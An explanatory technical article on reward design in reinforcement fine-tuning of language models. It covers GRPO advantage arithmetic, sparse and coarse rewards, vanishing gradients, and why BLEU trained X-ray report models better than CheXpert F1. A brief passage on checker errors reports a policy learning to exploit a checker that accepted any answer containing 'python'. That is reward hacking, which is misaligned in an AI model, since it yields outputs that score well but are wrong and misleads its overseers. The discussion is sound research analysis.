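# Reward-metric mismatch in reinforcement fine-tuning: why sparse task metrics can destabilise training while dense proxies such as BLEU help

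## Background: training by reward, and the metrics used as rewards

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses rewards to further train a language model. The model writes several outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Almost any way of turning text into a number can serve as the reward, such as checking whether a maths answer is right, counting the tests a program passes, predicting what human readers would prefer, or applying a metric that researchers already use to grade translations or medical reports.

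Using the task metric as the reward worked badly in several experiments, although it is the obvious choice because people will judge the finished model by it. Training on a proxy reward, a score that replaces the task metric during training, produced a better model even by the task metric. The explanation depends on how a reward changes the model.

### From a reward to an update

The trainer starts with a prompt, such as a maths question or an X-ray image with an instruction to describe it, and the current model samples several outputs. Researchers call this model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible texts for a given prompt. A scoring function assigns each output a number, and the trainer shifts the model's parameters slightly so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The next round uses new prompts and the updated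 policy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the reward need not be differentiable. The trainer differentiates only the model's probabilities, so the reward can be a word count or a pass-or-fail test.

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, works from reference texts. Each prompt has a text that somebody wrote or selected, and the trainer raises the probability of every next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text, given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a per-token update and contrasts it with reinforcement learning, which works on whole responses and also provides negative feedback. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the two methods into one formula:

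update = average over tokens of (coefficient × gradient of the token's log-probability)

In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens come from the reference texts and the coefficient is always 1. The model therefore gets a training signal at every token, even on prompts where its own attempts would fail, but training doesn't reward a correct answer worded differently from the reference. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the tokens come from the policy's own outputs and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative. This method can reinforce any wording that scores well, but only if the policy generates it.

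Supervised training also has a mismatch, because it optimises next-word prediction while evaluation applies a different metric to the finished text. This mismatch first led researchers to use rewards. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces how they tried to close the gap by using the evaluation metrics they cared about as rewards, in machine translation from 2016 and soon after in image captioning and summarisation.

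Many recent experiments do this with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares the outputs for one prompt with one another. The advantage of output *i*, which sets the direction and size of its update, is

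Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the output's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group, and σ is the within-group spread, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of an output receives the same advantage.

If four outputs for one maths question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The correct output therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct output, including those in any muddled steps, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, including any good ones.

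These figures use the population standard deviation, as do Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The choice of convention affects the estimate, as *OR Else* (2026) notes: dividing the summed squares by three instead of four would give 1.5 and −0.5. Two properties of the formula matter more than the convention:

- If all four outputs earn the same reward, right or wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no advantage at all. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent.
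- The scale of the rewards cancels. Rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same 1.73 and −0.58 (implementations often add a tiny constant to σ, which changes this only when the spread is close to zero). A metric whose scores all lie near 0.1 can push the policy as hard as one that runs from 0 to 1.

The advantages also depend on group size. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. By the same arithmetic, a single success among 64 would get an advantage of 7.9, and each failure would get −0.13.

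Two further parts of the algorithm limit the update. Clipping removes the incentive to keep pushing a token's probability in the favoured direction once it has moved a set fraction away from its value when the output was sampled. The KL penalty lowers the objective more as the policy's probabilities move further from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement fine-tuning. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

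### Four metrics that can serve as rewards

Exact match is 1 if the output gives the required answer or string and 0 otherwise. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the overlap of word sequences between an output and one or more reference texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual version, BLEU-4, counts sequences of up to four words.

The other two metrics come from radiology, where Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, trained a model to write chest X-ray reports. Both are F1 scores that compare the model's report with a radiologist's, combining precision (how much of what the model reported is right) and recall (how much of what it should have reported is there). CheXpert F1 measures agreement on 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture or "no finding", that a program extracts from the two reports. RadGraph F1 measures agreement on clinical entities, such as anatomical structures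 and lesions, and on the relations between them.

### What people mean by a sparse reward

Rewards such as exact match are usually criticised for being sparse. The term has at least three meanings, and fixing one kind of sparseness may not help with another.

In the strict sense, a reward is sparse if it is zero for most of the outputs the model currently produces. Sparseness therefore depends on both the reward and the model. For example, exact match on long division is sparse for a model that fails nearly every problem, but not for one that solves half of them.

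Some complaints about sparse rewards are really about coarse ones, which have few distinct values. A right-or-wrong check is coarse even when the model is right half the time. In the earlier group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, one of the three failures might have gone wrong only in its last line. Exact match would still score it the same as the two much worse attempts, giving all three an advantage of −0.58. If a graded reward scored the four outputs 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the advantages would be 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training would then make the near miss more likely instead of less, which is an improvement only if 0.6 was a fair grade.

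A reward can also be called sparse because it scores the whole output once, with no separate scores for individual words or steps. Gehrmann recalls a 2016 talk in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun criticised reinforcement learning for rewards much sparser than the signal in self-supervised learning, where a model predicts missing parts of its data and can check each prediction. *DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, in which a trained model scores every reasoning step and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. This did better than a single score at the end on two maths benchmarks.

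BLEU is only partly dense. An output that shares some phrasing with the reference usually scores above zero, and the scores take many values, so BLEU is neither sparse in the strict sense nor coarse. However, it gives each output a single score rather than scoring each token. In Guo and colleagues' equations, each report gets one BLEU-4 score and all its tokens share one advantage, although they credit BLEU-4 with "denser, token-level supervision". Clay and colleagues describe their own graded reward more carefully, as offering intermediate signals without a per-token reward.

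The distinction limits which explanations can account for why BLEU helps. If a model cannot learn because it never samples a success, the problem is that rewards are almost always zero. If a metric destabilises training because it gives different errors the same score, or jumps between a few values when the wording barely changes, the problem is coarseness. Credit assignment, the difficulty of working out which words in a long output earned the score, arises from having one score per output. BLEU, exact match and CheXpert F1 all score the output once, so credit assignment cannot explain why BLEU would beat the other two.

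### The puzzle, and the goal behind the metric

Clay and colleagues used a toy task to give the cleanest demonstration that the task metric can be the worse reward. They trained small language models to produce one exact film quotation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters initially produced it about 0.5% of the time. Training with a reward only for outputs that contained the quotation raised this to 10%. Training with a reward based on edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the output from the quotation) raised it to nearly 50%. Both results count exact matches, so the model trained on that metric scored far lower on it than the model trained on edit distance. Both rewards use the same information, the text of the quotation, so the shape of the reward is the likely cause of the difference.

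The result reversed when supervised training had first raised the model's success rate to about 14%. The all-or-nothing reward then took the same model to 98.7%, and edit distance did less well. Clay and colleagues suspect that edit distance gave too little extra reward for the exact string over a close approximation. In these experiments, the graded proxy was therefore the better reward only when the model almost never succeeded at the start.

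Their second experiment had a larger effect but a weaker control. After training with reward only for the correct final answer, a model solved one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 10.2% of attempts. The same model solved it in 92.2% of attempts when trained with partial credit for five intermediate results. The partial credit gave the model information about which steps lead to the solution, which the answer check did not, so the gain may come as much from that information as from the finer grading.

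The pattern is more puzzling outside such toy settings, because the proxy may measure a quality that seems unrelated to the target metric. In Guo and colleagues' work on X-ray reports, rewarding CheXpert F1, which scores diagnostic labels, led to policy collapse (a sudden loss of output quality from which the run does not recover). Rewarding BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with a radiologist's report, raised CheXpert F1.

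CheXpert F1 and BLEU are both proxies for what a hospital wants, which is a report that helps a doctor treat a patient correctly. CheXpert F1 compares labels that a program extracts from two texts. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, a finding counts only if the report asserts it, so a report that rules out pneumonia gets the same label as one that never mentions it. The program also makes mistakes. For a few reports in the training data it returned no positive label, not even "no finding", and the researchers added one by hand. Gehrmann notes more generally that evaluation metrics are designed as proxies for human judgment, and Lambert calls rewards learned from human preferences "at best a proxy objective".

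So there are two gaps, one between the proxy reward and the task metric and another between the task metric and the real goal. The second gap doesn't exist in the film-quotation task, where the only goal is to produce the string, but it is wide for X-ray reports. An experiment that trains on BLEU-4 and measures CheXpert F1 tests only the first gap. Finding out whether the reports became more useful would require other evidence, such as the judgment of radiologists who read them beside the images.

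## Why a reward that is almost always zero teaches little

Take a reward that pays 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else, and a policy that answers a given prompt correctly with probability p. The expected reward is then simply p, so training tries to raise p. It has to do this through the model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. If success and failure were the only two options, with z the logit for success and the logit for failure fixed at 0, the softmax would give

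p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the gradient of the expected reward with respect to z would be

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

This gradient peaks at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. At p = 3.5% it is about 0.034, and at p = 0.5% it is about 0.005, a fiftieth of the peak. It is just as small at p = 99.5%, but there the model has almost nothing left to learn.

The same factor, p(1 − p), appears in a full language model, where many different texts may count as a success. Each output has a direction in parameter space that makes it more likely. The gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average directions for successes and failures. So even when those averages clearly differ, a small p shrinks the gradient and therefore the training step.

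### Groups in which every output fails

The policy gradient is an average over everything the policy might write, but training estimates it from only the sampled outputs. When the probability of success, p, is small, these outputs usually all fail, and the group's rewards give GRPO no learning signal. The probability that G independent outputs all fail is (1 − p)^G. With eight outputs and p = 0.5%, that is 0.995⁸, or about 96%.

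| Success probability p | All fail, G = 8 | All fail, G = 64 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 73% | 598 |
| 3.5% | 75% | 10% | 85 |
| 14% | 30% | under 0.1% | 20 |
| 50% | 0.4% | practically never | 5 |

At p = 0.5%, then, only about one group in 25 affects the policy through the reward. At 3.5% it is one in four.

GRPO partly makes up for this when a group contains a success. A single success among eight outputs has a reward 0.875 above the group's mean, and dividing by the within-group spread raises its advantage to 2.65. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that this division replaces the factor p(1 − p) with its square root. At p = 0.5%, the factor is a seventh of its peak instead of a fiftieth. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the same effect as a change of objective.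 REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, maximises p, while GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p). That function is steep near zero, so a small gain on a prompt that the model rarely solves counts for more. The division doesn't help when every output in a group fails, because their rewards are all the same.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an extreme case. The team chose a task far beyond the base model and used an exact check as the reward, which stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Every attempt in every group failed, although the code had no faults.

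A tied group, in which every attempt earns the same reward, can still affect the policy through the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems that a model got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts each. When the model was trained on these problems alone, the KL penalty dominated the update and mostly kept the policy near the reference model.

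Tied groups don't explain every prompt that a model fails to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts on which training made slow progress, with eight outputs per group. Across the five runs, every prompt produced some groups with mixed results. For 35 of the prompts, mixed groups were at least as common as for the average prompt that the model learned. GRPO's division by the spread didn't hold these prompts back either, since it enlarged their updates about 17% more than those for easy prompts. Something else must have slowed learning, perhaps that the rare successes had little in common for the model to learn from.

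### Little variation in reward, little gradient

The general argument goes back to Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They prove a bound that holds for any reward between −1 and 1, graded or not:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward for prompt x, and L is the length of the output in tokens. The term γ measures how strongly the model's logits can respond to a change in its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's possible outputs for that prompt. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The mean reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish while the policy is still far from its best.

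A small standard deviation in reward makes the expected gradient small for two reasons. First, the expected gradient depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and one output can gain only what others lose. Second, a small standard deviation means either that all outputs score about the same or that the ones scoring differently are very unlikely. Training has little effect on a very unlikely output because, under the softmax, a change in its logit moves its probability by an amount roughly proportional to that probability. An excellent but very rare output therefore adds little to the expected gradient.

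Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the policy would write. Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute very little compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues measured how common the problem was on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base, with proximal policy optimization. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which the average reward was low and the reward barely varied. Two of these datasets were NarrativeQA, where the model must answer questions about a passage, and ToTTo, where it must describe a table in one sentence. The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of attempting the task, so nearly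 all their outputs received similarly low rewards.

Reinforcement fine-tuning changed average reward least on prompts whose rewards initially varied little. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial variation in reward and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 with reinforcement fine-tuning and 0.05 with supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews with few low-variation prompts, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement fine-tuning also fell further behind supervised fine-tuning where low-variation prompts were more common.

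The rewards in these tests were task metrics or learned reward models, not pass-or-fail checks. Even a reward designed to be dense teaches the policy nothing if all the policy's outputs get the same low score, because learning depends on differences in score among those outputs.

Razin and colleagues ran a second set of experiments that ruled out poor sampling as the explanation for the benchmark results, since training cannot reinforce a good output that is never sampled. They used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its predictions over several labels per example, and then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement fine-tuning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning reached it quickly. They also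 prove that, for a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement fine-tuning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², while the time for supervised fine-tuning grows no faster than ln(1/s). For s = 0.01, ignoring constants, these values are 10,000 and about 5.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) later studied how many scored outputs a learner needs. Their linear model writes a response token by token and earns a reward only if the whole response is right. If it starts with probability α of writing the right response, the number of scored outputs it needs grows roughly as 1/α, which is manageable at α = 0.5%. But a model that guesses among k options for each of N tokens has α = 1/k^N, so with ten options and 20 tokens it needs on the order of 10²⁰ scored outputs. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no other learner limited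 to such a reward could do much better.

A reward that checks the response after every token cuts the worst case from about k^N checks to about N × k, or 200 in the same example, because the learner can find each correct token before moving on to the next. Such a reward gives a much stronger signal than BLEU or edit distance because it shows exactly where the response first goes wrong.

### One sentence, several starting points

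Clay and colleagues used the film-quotation experiment to test the role of the starting probability. They made two altered copies of each of four models. They gave one copy supervised training on film quotations, with the target making up 20% of the examples, which raised its chance of writing the target. They trained the other copy with the objective reversed, to steer it away from the quotation. They then ran reinforcement fine-tuning with each reward and counted how often the models wrote the exact string. The exact-match reward also penalised extra text.

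| Starting model | Before | After exact match | After edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unaltered | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unaltered | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unaltered | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unaltered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained towards the quotation | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained towards it | 28.8% | 99.6% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained towards it | 14.0% | 98.7% | lower than with exact match |
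| Qwen2-1.5B, trained towards it | 8.0% | 92.5% | over 90% |
| All four, trained away from it | 0% | 0% | failed |

Qwen2-7B was able to learn from a reward that was zero for more than 96% of outputs. Its reward curve stayed flat for about 40 steps and then climbed quickly. The group calculation suggests that learning speeds up because each success makes the next one more likely, so fewer groups contain only failures. At a success rate of 0.5%, the same process starts far more slowly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" with exact match, although their table gives it 10.0%.

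Edit distance was less reliable than that one result suggests. Qwen2-1.5B started almost as high as Qwen3-1.7B but reached only 7.0%. The unaltered Qwen3-8B never wrote the quotation and did not improve with either reward. That is odd for a graded score, since some wrong texts are closer to the quotation than others. Perhaps its outputs all scored about equally badly, as in the GRUE cases, but this isn't clear from the experiment. The models trained away from the quotation also stayed at zero with both rewards.

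The formula for the graded reward helps explain why it was the worse choice for the well-prepared Qwen3-1.7B. The reward is 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits between the output and the target, and n is the length of the longer text. The target has 68 characters and spells "youre" without an apostrophe. An output that added the apostrophe but was otherwise perfect would score 1 − 1/69, or 0.986, while exact match would give it 0. Once a model regularly writes near misses, exact match separates them from correct outputs far more sharply.

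The experiment with one problem from the 2025 AIME, which used the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, followed the same design:

| Training | Trained towards the answer | Unaltered | Trained away from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Correct answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The unaltered model solved this problem in 3.9% of attempts at the start, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B wrote the film quotation. Yet rewarding only the right answer raised Qwen2-7B to 99.9% and this model to just 10.2%. The comparison is loose because the runs differ in both model and task, but it shows that the starting probability alone cannot predict whether a sparse reward will work. Each successful quotation reinforces the same tokens because the string is fixed, whereas correct solutions to a maths problem can differ a great deal.

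Clay and colleagues designed the partial credit specifically for this problem. A language model with 32 billion parameters acted as judge and looked for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later steps earned more so that the policy wouldn't learn to complete only the easy ones. The correct answer, 117, earned 1. The answer 118 earned 0.6 because it comes from a known slip at the end, counting one solution twice. A response lost 0.3 for going round in circles and 0.5 for leaving out the answer box. Few real tasks would allow this much preparation. The evaluation also used the same problem as the training, so the jump to 92.2% shows that such guidance can help a model reach a solution it rarely finds, but not that the model got better at other problems.

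Partial credit can give a policy something to learn from without leading it to the right answer. With partial credit, the model trained away from the answer raised its average reward to about 0.6, though it never answered correctly. Clay and colleagues see this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most an attempt can earn without the right answer, whether by completing all five steps or by answering 118.

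### Remedies that keep the reward

A trainer can also keep the sparse reward and raise the number of groups with mixed results.

A supervised warm start, which means training first on reference texts, raises p before reinforcement fine-tuning begins. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues obtained an average test reward of 0.116 from reinforcement fine-tuning alone and 0.544 after a supervised phase. They also tried higher learning rates, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output, but none of these improved the training reward. A higher learning rate enlarges the update for every prompt, so prompts with little variation still get smaller updates than the others. More random sampling rarely finds useful texts because the space of possible texts is enormous.

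The supervised warm start can be small. With 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, reinforcement fine-tuning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase. The reduction may be smaller on other datasets. This is probably possible because the supervised phase only has to get the model to attempt the task, so that some attempts score better than others. The models were small by current standards, and the warm start still needs reference texts, which someone has to write or collect.

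Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately ruled out a warm start. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, and it never succeeded when the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried GRPO without dividing by the spread of the rewards, and three methods meant for hard problems: finer credit assignment, rewards for progress, and an incentive for varied attempts. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes each, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

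Two of the failed methods score individual steps, but their rewards can still be sparse because they score a step by completing the solution several times from that point and counting the successes. If no completion succeeds, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then had a stronger model write the completions for the progress rewards, which made about half or more of the step scores nonzero. The policy still failed, and often filled its outputs with repeated characters. They suspect the stronger model's way of solving the task was too different from the policy's.

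Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the reward or the algorithm. Even easier graphs, with only two branches or with paths of only two nodes, didn't help when mixed in on their own. With two branches, for instance, the model learned to check two and stop. Mixing all the sizes together also worked, so the trainer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only this one task.

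Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a theoretical reason why the gaps between difficulty levels in the training data matter. They analyse a small transformer that must carry out a chain of operations and is rewarded only if the final result is right. Beyond a critical chain length, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small. If the training set also contains slightly shorter chains, the model learns those first and then starts to succeed on the next length up. If it contains only very short and very long chains, progress stops for a long time and then jumps, or never resumes. Their experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths followed this pattern.

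Larger groups are less likely to contain only failures, but the number of outputs needed rises quickly. At a success rate of p = 0.5%, 73% of groups of 64 outputs still have no success. Eight groups of eight contain as many successes on average as one group of 64. If p is effectively zero, no practical group size is large enough. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse a variant that keeps sampling only until it finds a success or reaches a limit. It needs fewer prompts, but for responses that the model almost never writes, the number of reward checks still grows exponentially with length.

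**Dropping tied groups.** DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, scores each group, discards those whose outputs all received the same reward, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have had zero advantages anyway, so the benefit is a steadier number of useful examples per update. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the trainer still uses compute to generate the outputs it discards. At p = 0.5% and eight outputs per group, it would generate about 25 groups for each one it keeps.

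Newer methods therefore try to spot such groups earlier. *Selective Rollout* (2026) looks for them while the model is still writing the outputs, and describes another method, GRESO, that predicts them from earlier results on the same prompt. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* estimates each prompt's difficulty before sampling and keeps the prompts of medium difficulty. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a second, small model to predict from a question alone how much its rewards will vary. Across five models, their method needed 28% to 64% fewer training steps to match ordinary GRPO on a set of more than three million maths problems. Those figures account for the second model's computation, since it used one of the eight processors.

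Removing ties does not always help by itself. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 with plain GRPO and 70.6 when the trainer replaced tied groups. *ReNCE* (2026) did better with a stricter rule than by removing ties alone. The stricter rule kept only prompts that the model got wrong at least half the time. Both rules still need some successes, so a prompt that the model never solves drops out of training until the model improves enough on other prompts to solve it sometimes.

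Changing the reward can reduce the number of ties. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), coding agents rewarded by a final pass-or-fail check produced far more tied groups than agents graded against a rubric. The pass-or-fail runs also became unstable late in training, while the rubric run stayed stable.

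## How coarse metrics score different errors alike and can unsettle training

A reward that is often above zero can still guide training badly if it is coarse, because outputs of very different quality receive the same score. For example, exact match scores a film quotation with one extra apostrophe the same as a string of nonsense.

Labels for medical findings produce ties that are harder to notice. The labels behind CheXpert F1 don't record where in the chest a finding is. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, an X-ray shows a consolidation, a patch of lung filled with fluid instead of air, in the right lower lung. After supervised training, their model reported it in the left lower lobe. That report gets the same consolidation label as one that names the correct lung.

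The metric counts only asserted findings, so it also gives the same score to a report that suspects a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), one that rules it out and one that never mentions it, though a doctor might act differently on each.

Suppose the consolidation is the only true finding and the policy writes four reports. One places it in the correct lung, one places it in the wrong lung, and two miss it. If nothing else differs, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the report with the wrong lung as strongly as the correct one.

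The tie can entrench the mistake. If each whole report were one option in a softmax, the expected gradient on its logit would be its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two tied reports scored above the average, the logit of the more common one would increase more. A policy that already writes "left" more often than "right" would then favour "left" even more.

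A reward based only on the final answer also gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models that reason about images, and used a second model to check whether the reasoning was logical, whether it fitted the image and known facts, and whether the answer followed from it. Their reward multiplies the average of these checks by the answer score, so correct answers can receive different rewards while wrong ones still get nothing for their reasoning. Adding the checks to an answer-only reward raised scores on four reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Some of that gain may come from the second model's knowledge, since it supplied information that the answer key lacked.

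### One phrase can decide the score

Coarse metrics also jump. F1 for a single report can be written as

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the findings that the report correctly names, FP the false findings it adds, and FN the true findings it misses. The fewer true findings there are, the more each phrase matters:

| Report | One true finding | Five true findings |
|---|---|---|
| Names every true finding and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
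| Adds one false finding | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Misses one true finding | 0 | 0.89 |

When an X-ray has only one true finding, hedging that finding lowers the report's score from 1 to 0. For example, changing "there is a pleural effusion" to "there may be a pleural effusion" turns a positive label into an uncertain one, which counts as 0. A single error can also reduce the score to 0 when the X-ray is normal, because its only positive label is "no finding". A report that asserts a disease loses that label and gains a false one, so it scores 0 however accurate its other sentences are.

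### Wrong labels and blurred credit

The labelling program also misreads some reports. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. For a pass-or-fail check, they write the expected reward as

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × truth

Here truth is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The checker accepts wrong outputs at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a and leaves the useful signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones keeps 70% of the signal.

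*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this relation by adding errors at known rates to the unit tests that scored a three-billion-parameter model's code. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned when J was positive, made no progress when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. With a perfect checker, the model solved 20.8% of problems at the first attempt. When J was 0.3, it solved 16.0% if most errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances.

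How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In another study in the survey, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that individual errors break ties. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group leaves them tied and the policy unaffected. With a 10% chance of error on each output, about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸) of such groups will contain at least one false success, and GRPO will push the policy towards it.

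Credit assignment also adds noise, under BLEU as much as under CheXpert F1. If one phrase about an effusion makes a report score higher than the others in its group, training also reinforces that report's other sentences, including any false ones that the labels don't cover. These accidental effects tend to cancel out over many groups, but they are present in each update.

Some versions of GRPO add a length bias. They average the loss over the tokens of each output, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) links this to a tendency to write longer wrong answers. Guo and colleagues instead averaged the loss over all the tokens in a group.

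### Does a large spread destabilise training?

Guo and colleagues attribute the instability of training on CheXpert F1 to how widely its scores vary. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images, both before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, and calculated each metric's standard deviation within each group of four. CheXpert F1 varied a lot, and they argue that this produces high-variance gradients, which would explain why training on it collapsed.

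However, their training method divides by the same standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the rewards. Take four reports with BLEU-4 scores of 0.140, 0.141, 0.142 and 0.143. Their mean is 0.1415 and their standard deviation is 0.00112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four reports with scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have a spread more than 300 times as large and exactly the same advantages. (Adding a constant of 0.0001 to the denominator would reduce the 1.34 in the BLEU group to 1.23.)

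GRPO can also erase the size of a difference in reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on the fraction of outputs that receive each. If three reports score 1 and the fourth adds a false finding and scores 0.67, the advantages are 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the fourth instead misses the only true finding and scores 0, the advantages are the same, so GRPO penalises both errors equally.

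Part of the spread does survive the division. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update for one prompt is

update = σ × (average direction of the correct outputs − average direction of the wrong ones)

with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, where k of the G outputs are correct. A direction here is the parameter change that makes an output more likely. An evenly split group therefore has a larger update than a lopsided one, other things being equal. But this σ depends only on how the outputs divide between the two values, and it would be the same if the values were 0.140 and 0.141. In a group of four, as in Guo and colleagues' runs, it is 0.433 for a 1–3 split and 0.5 for a 2–2 split. A difference of 15% is unlikely to explain a collapse.

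A small spread did not guarantee stability either, because Guo and colleagues' runs with BLEU-4 also collapsed when they removed the KL penalty. Training on CheXpert F1 may well be unstable, but the size of its within-group spread is not enough to explain why.

### What could still cause a collapse

A lone success can produce a large advantage. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to G whenever the outputs don't all score the same. The largest possible advantage is therefore √(G − 1), which occurs when one output's score differs and all the others tie. For one success among 64 outputs, this gives the 7.9 calculated earlier. If that success is a labelling error, the update pushes the policy strongly towards a bad output. In a group of four, the limit is only 1.73, whether the reward is BLEU-4 or CheXpert F1.

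Labelling errors are a more plausible cause. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one controlled arithmetic task, training with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no such errors. A policy could similarly learn to exploit a labelling program that consistently misreads some phrasing. Guo and colleagues don't report whether that happened with CheXpert F1.

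Random errors can sometimes be harmful, though. With the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in the survey still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% without errors. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. J would still be 0.4 at that rate, which predicts only slower learning, so the model's stability also matters.

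Updates from different prompts may also point in different directions. Each update contrasts better outputs with worse ones, including every accidental difference in their wording. Suppose each update has a useful part of size 0.1, which points the same way for every prompt, and an accidental part of size 1, which points in a random direction. Averaging over n prompts leaves the useful part at 0.1 and reduces the accidental part to about 1/√n. With eight prompts, the accidental part is still about 3.5 times as large as the useful part, and it takes 100 prompts to make them equal.

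CheXpert F1 could more plausibly produce high-variance gradients by making the updates point in inconsistent directions. The advantages would keep their normal size, but a few phrases, some of them misread, would decide which report scores higher. Comparing the gradients from different prompts under each reward would test this, but Guo and colleagues measured only the spread of the scores.

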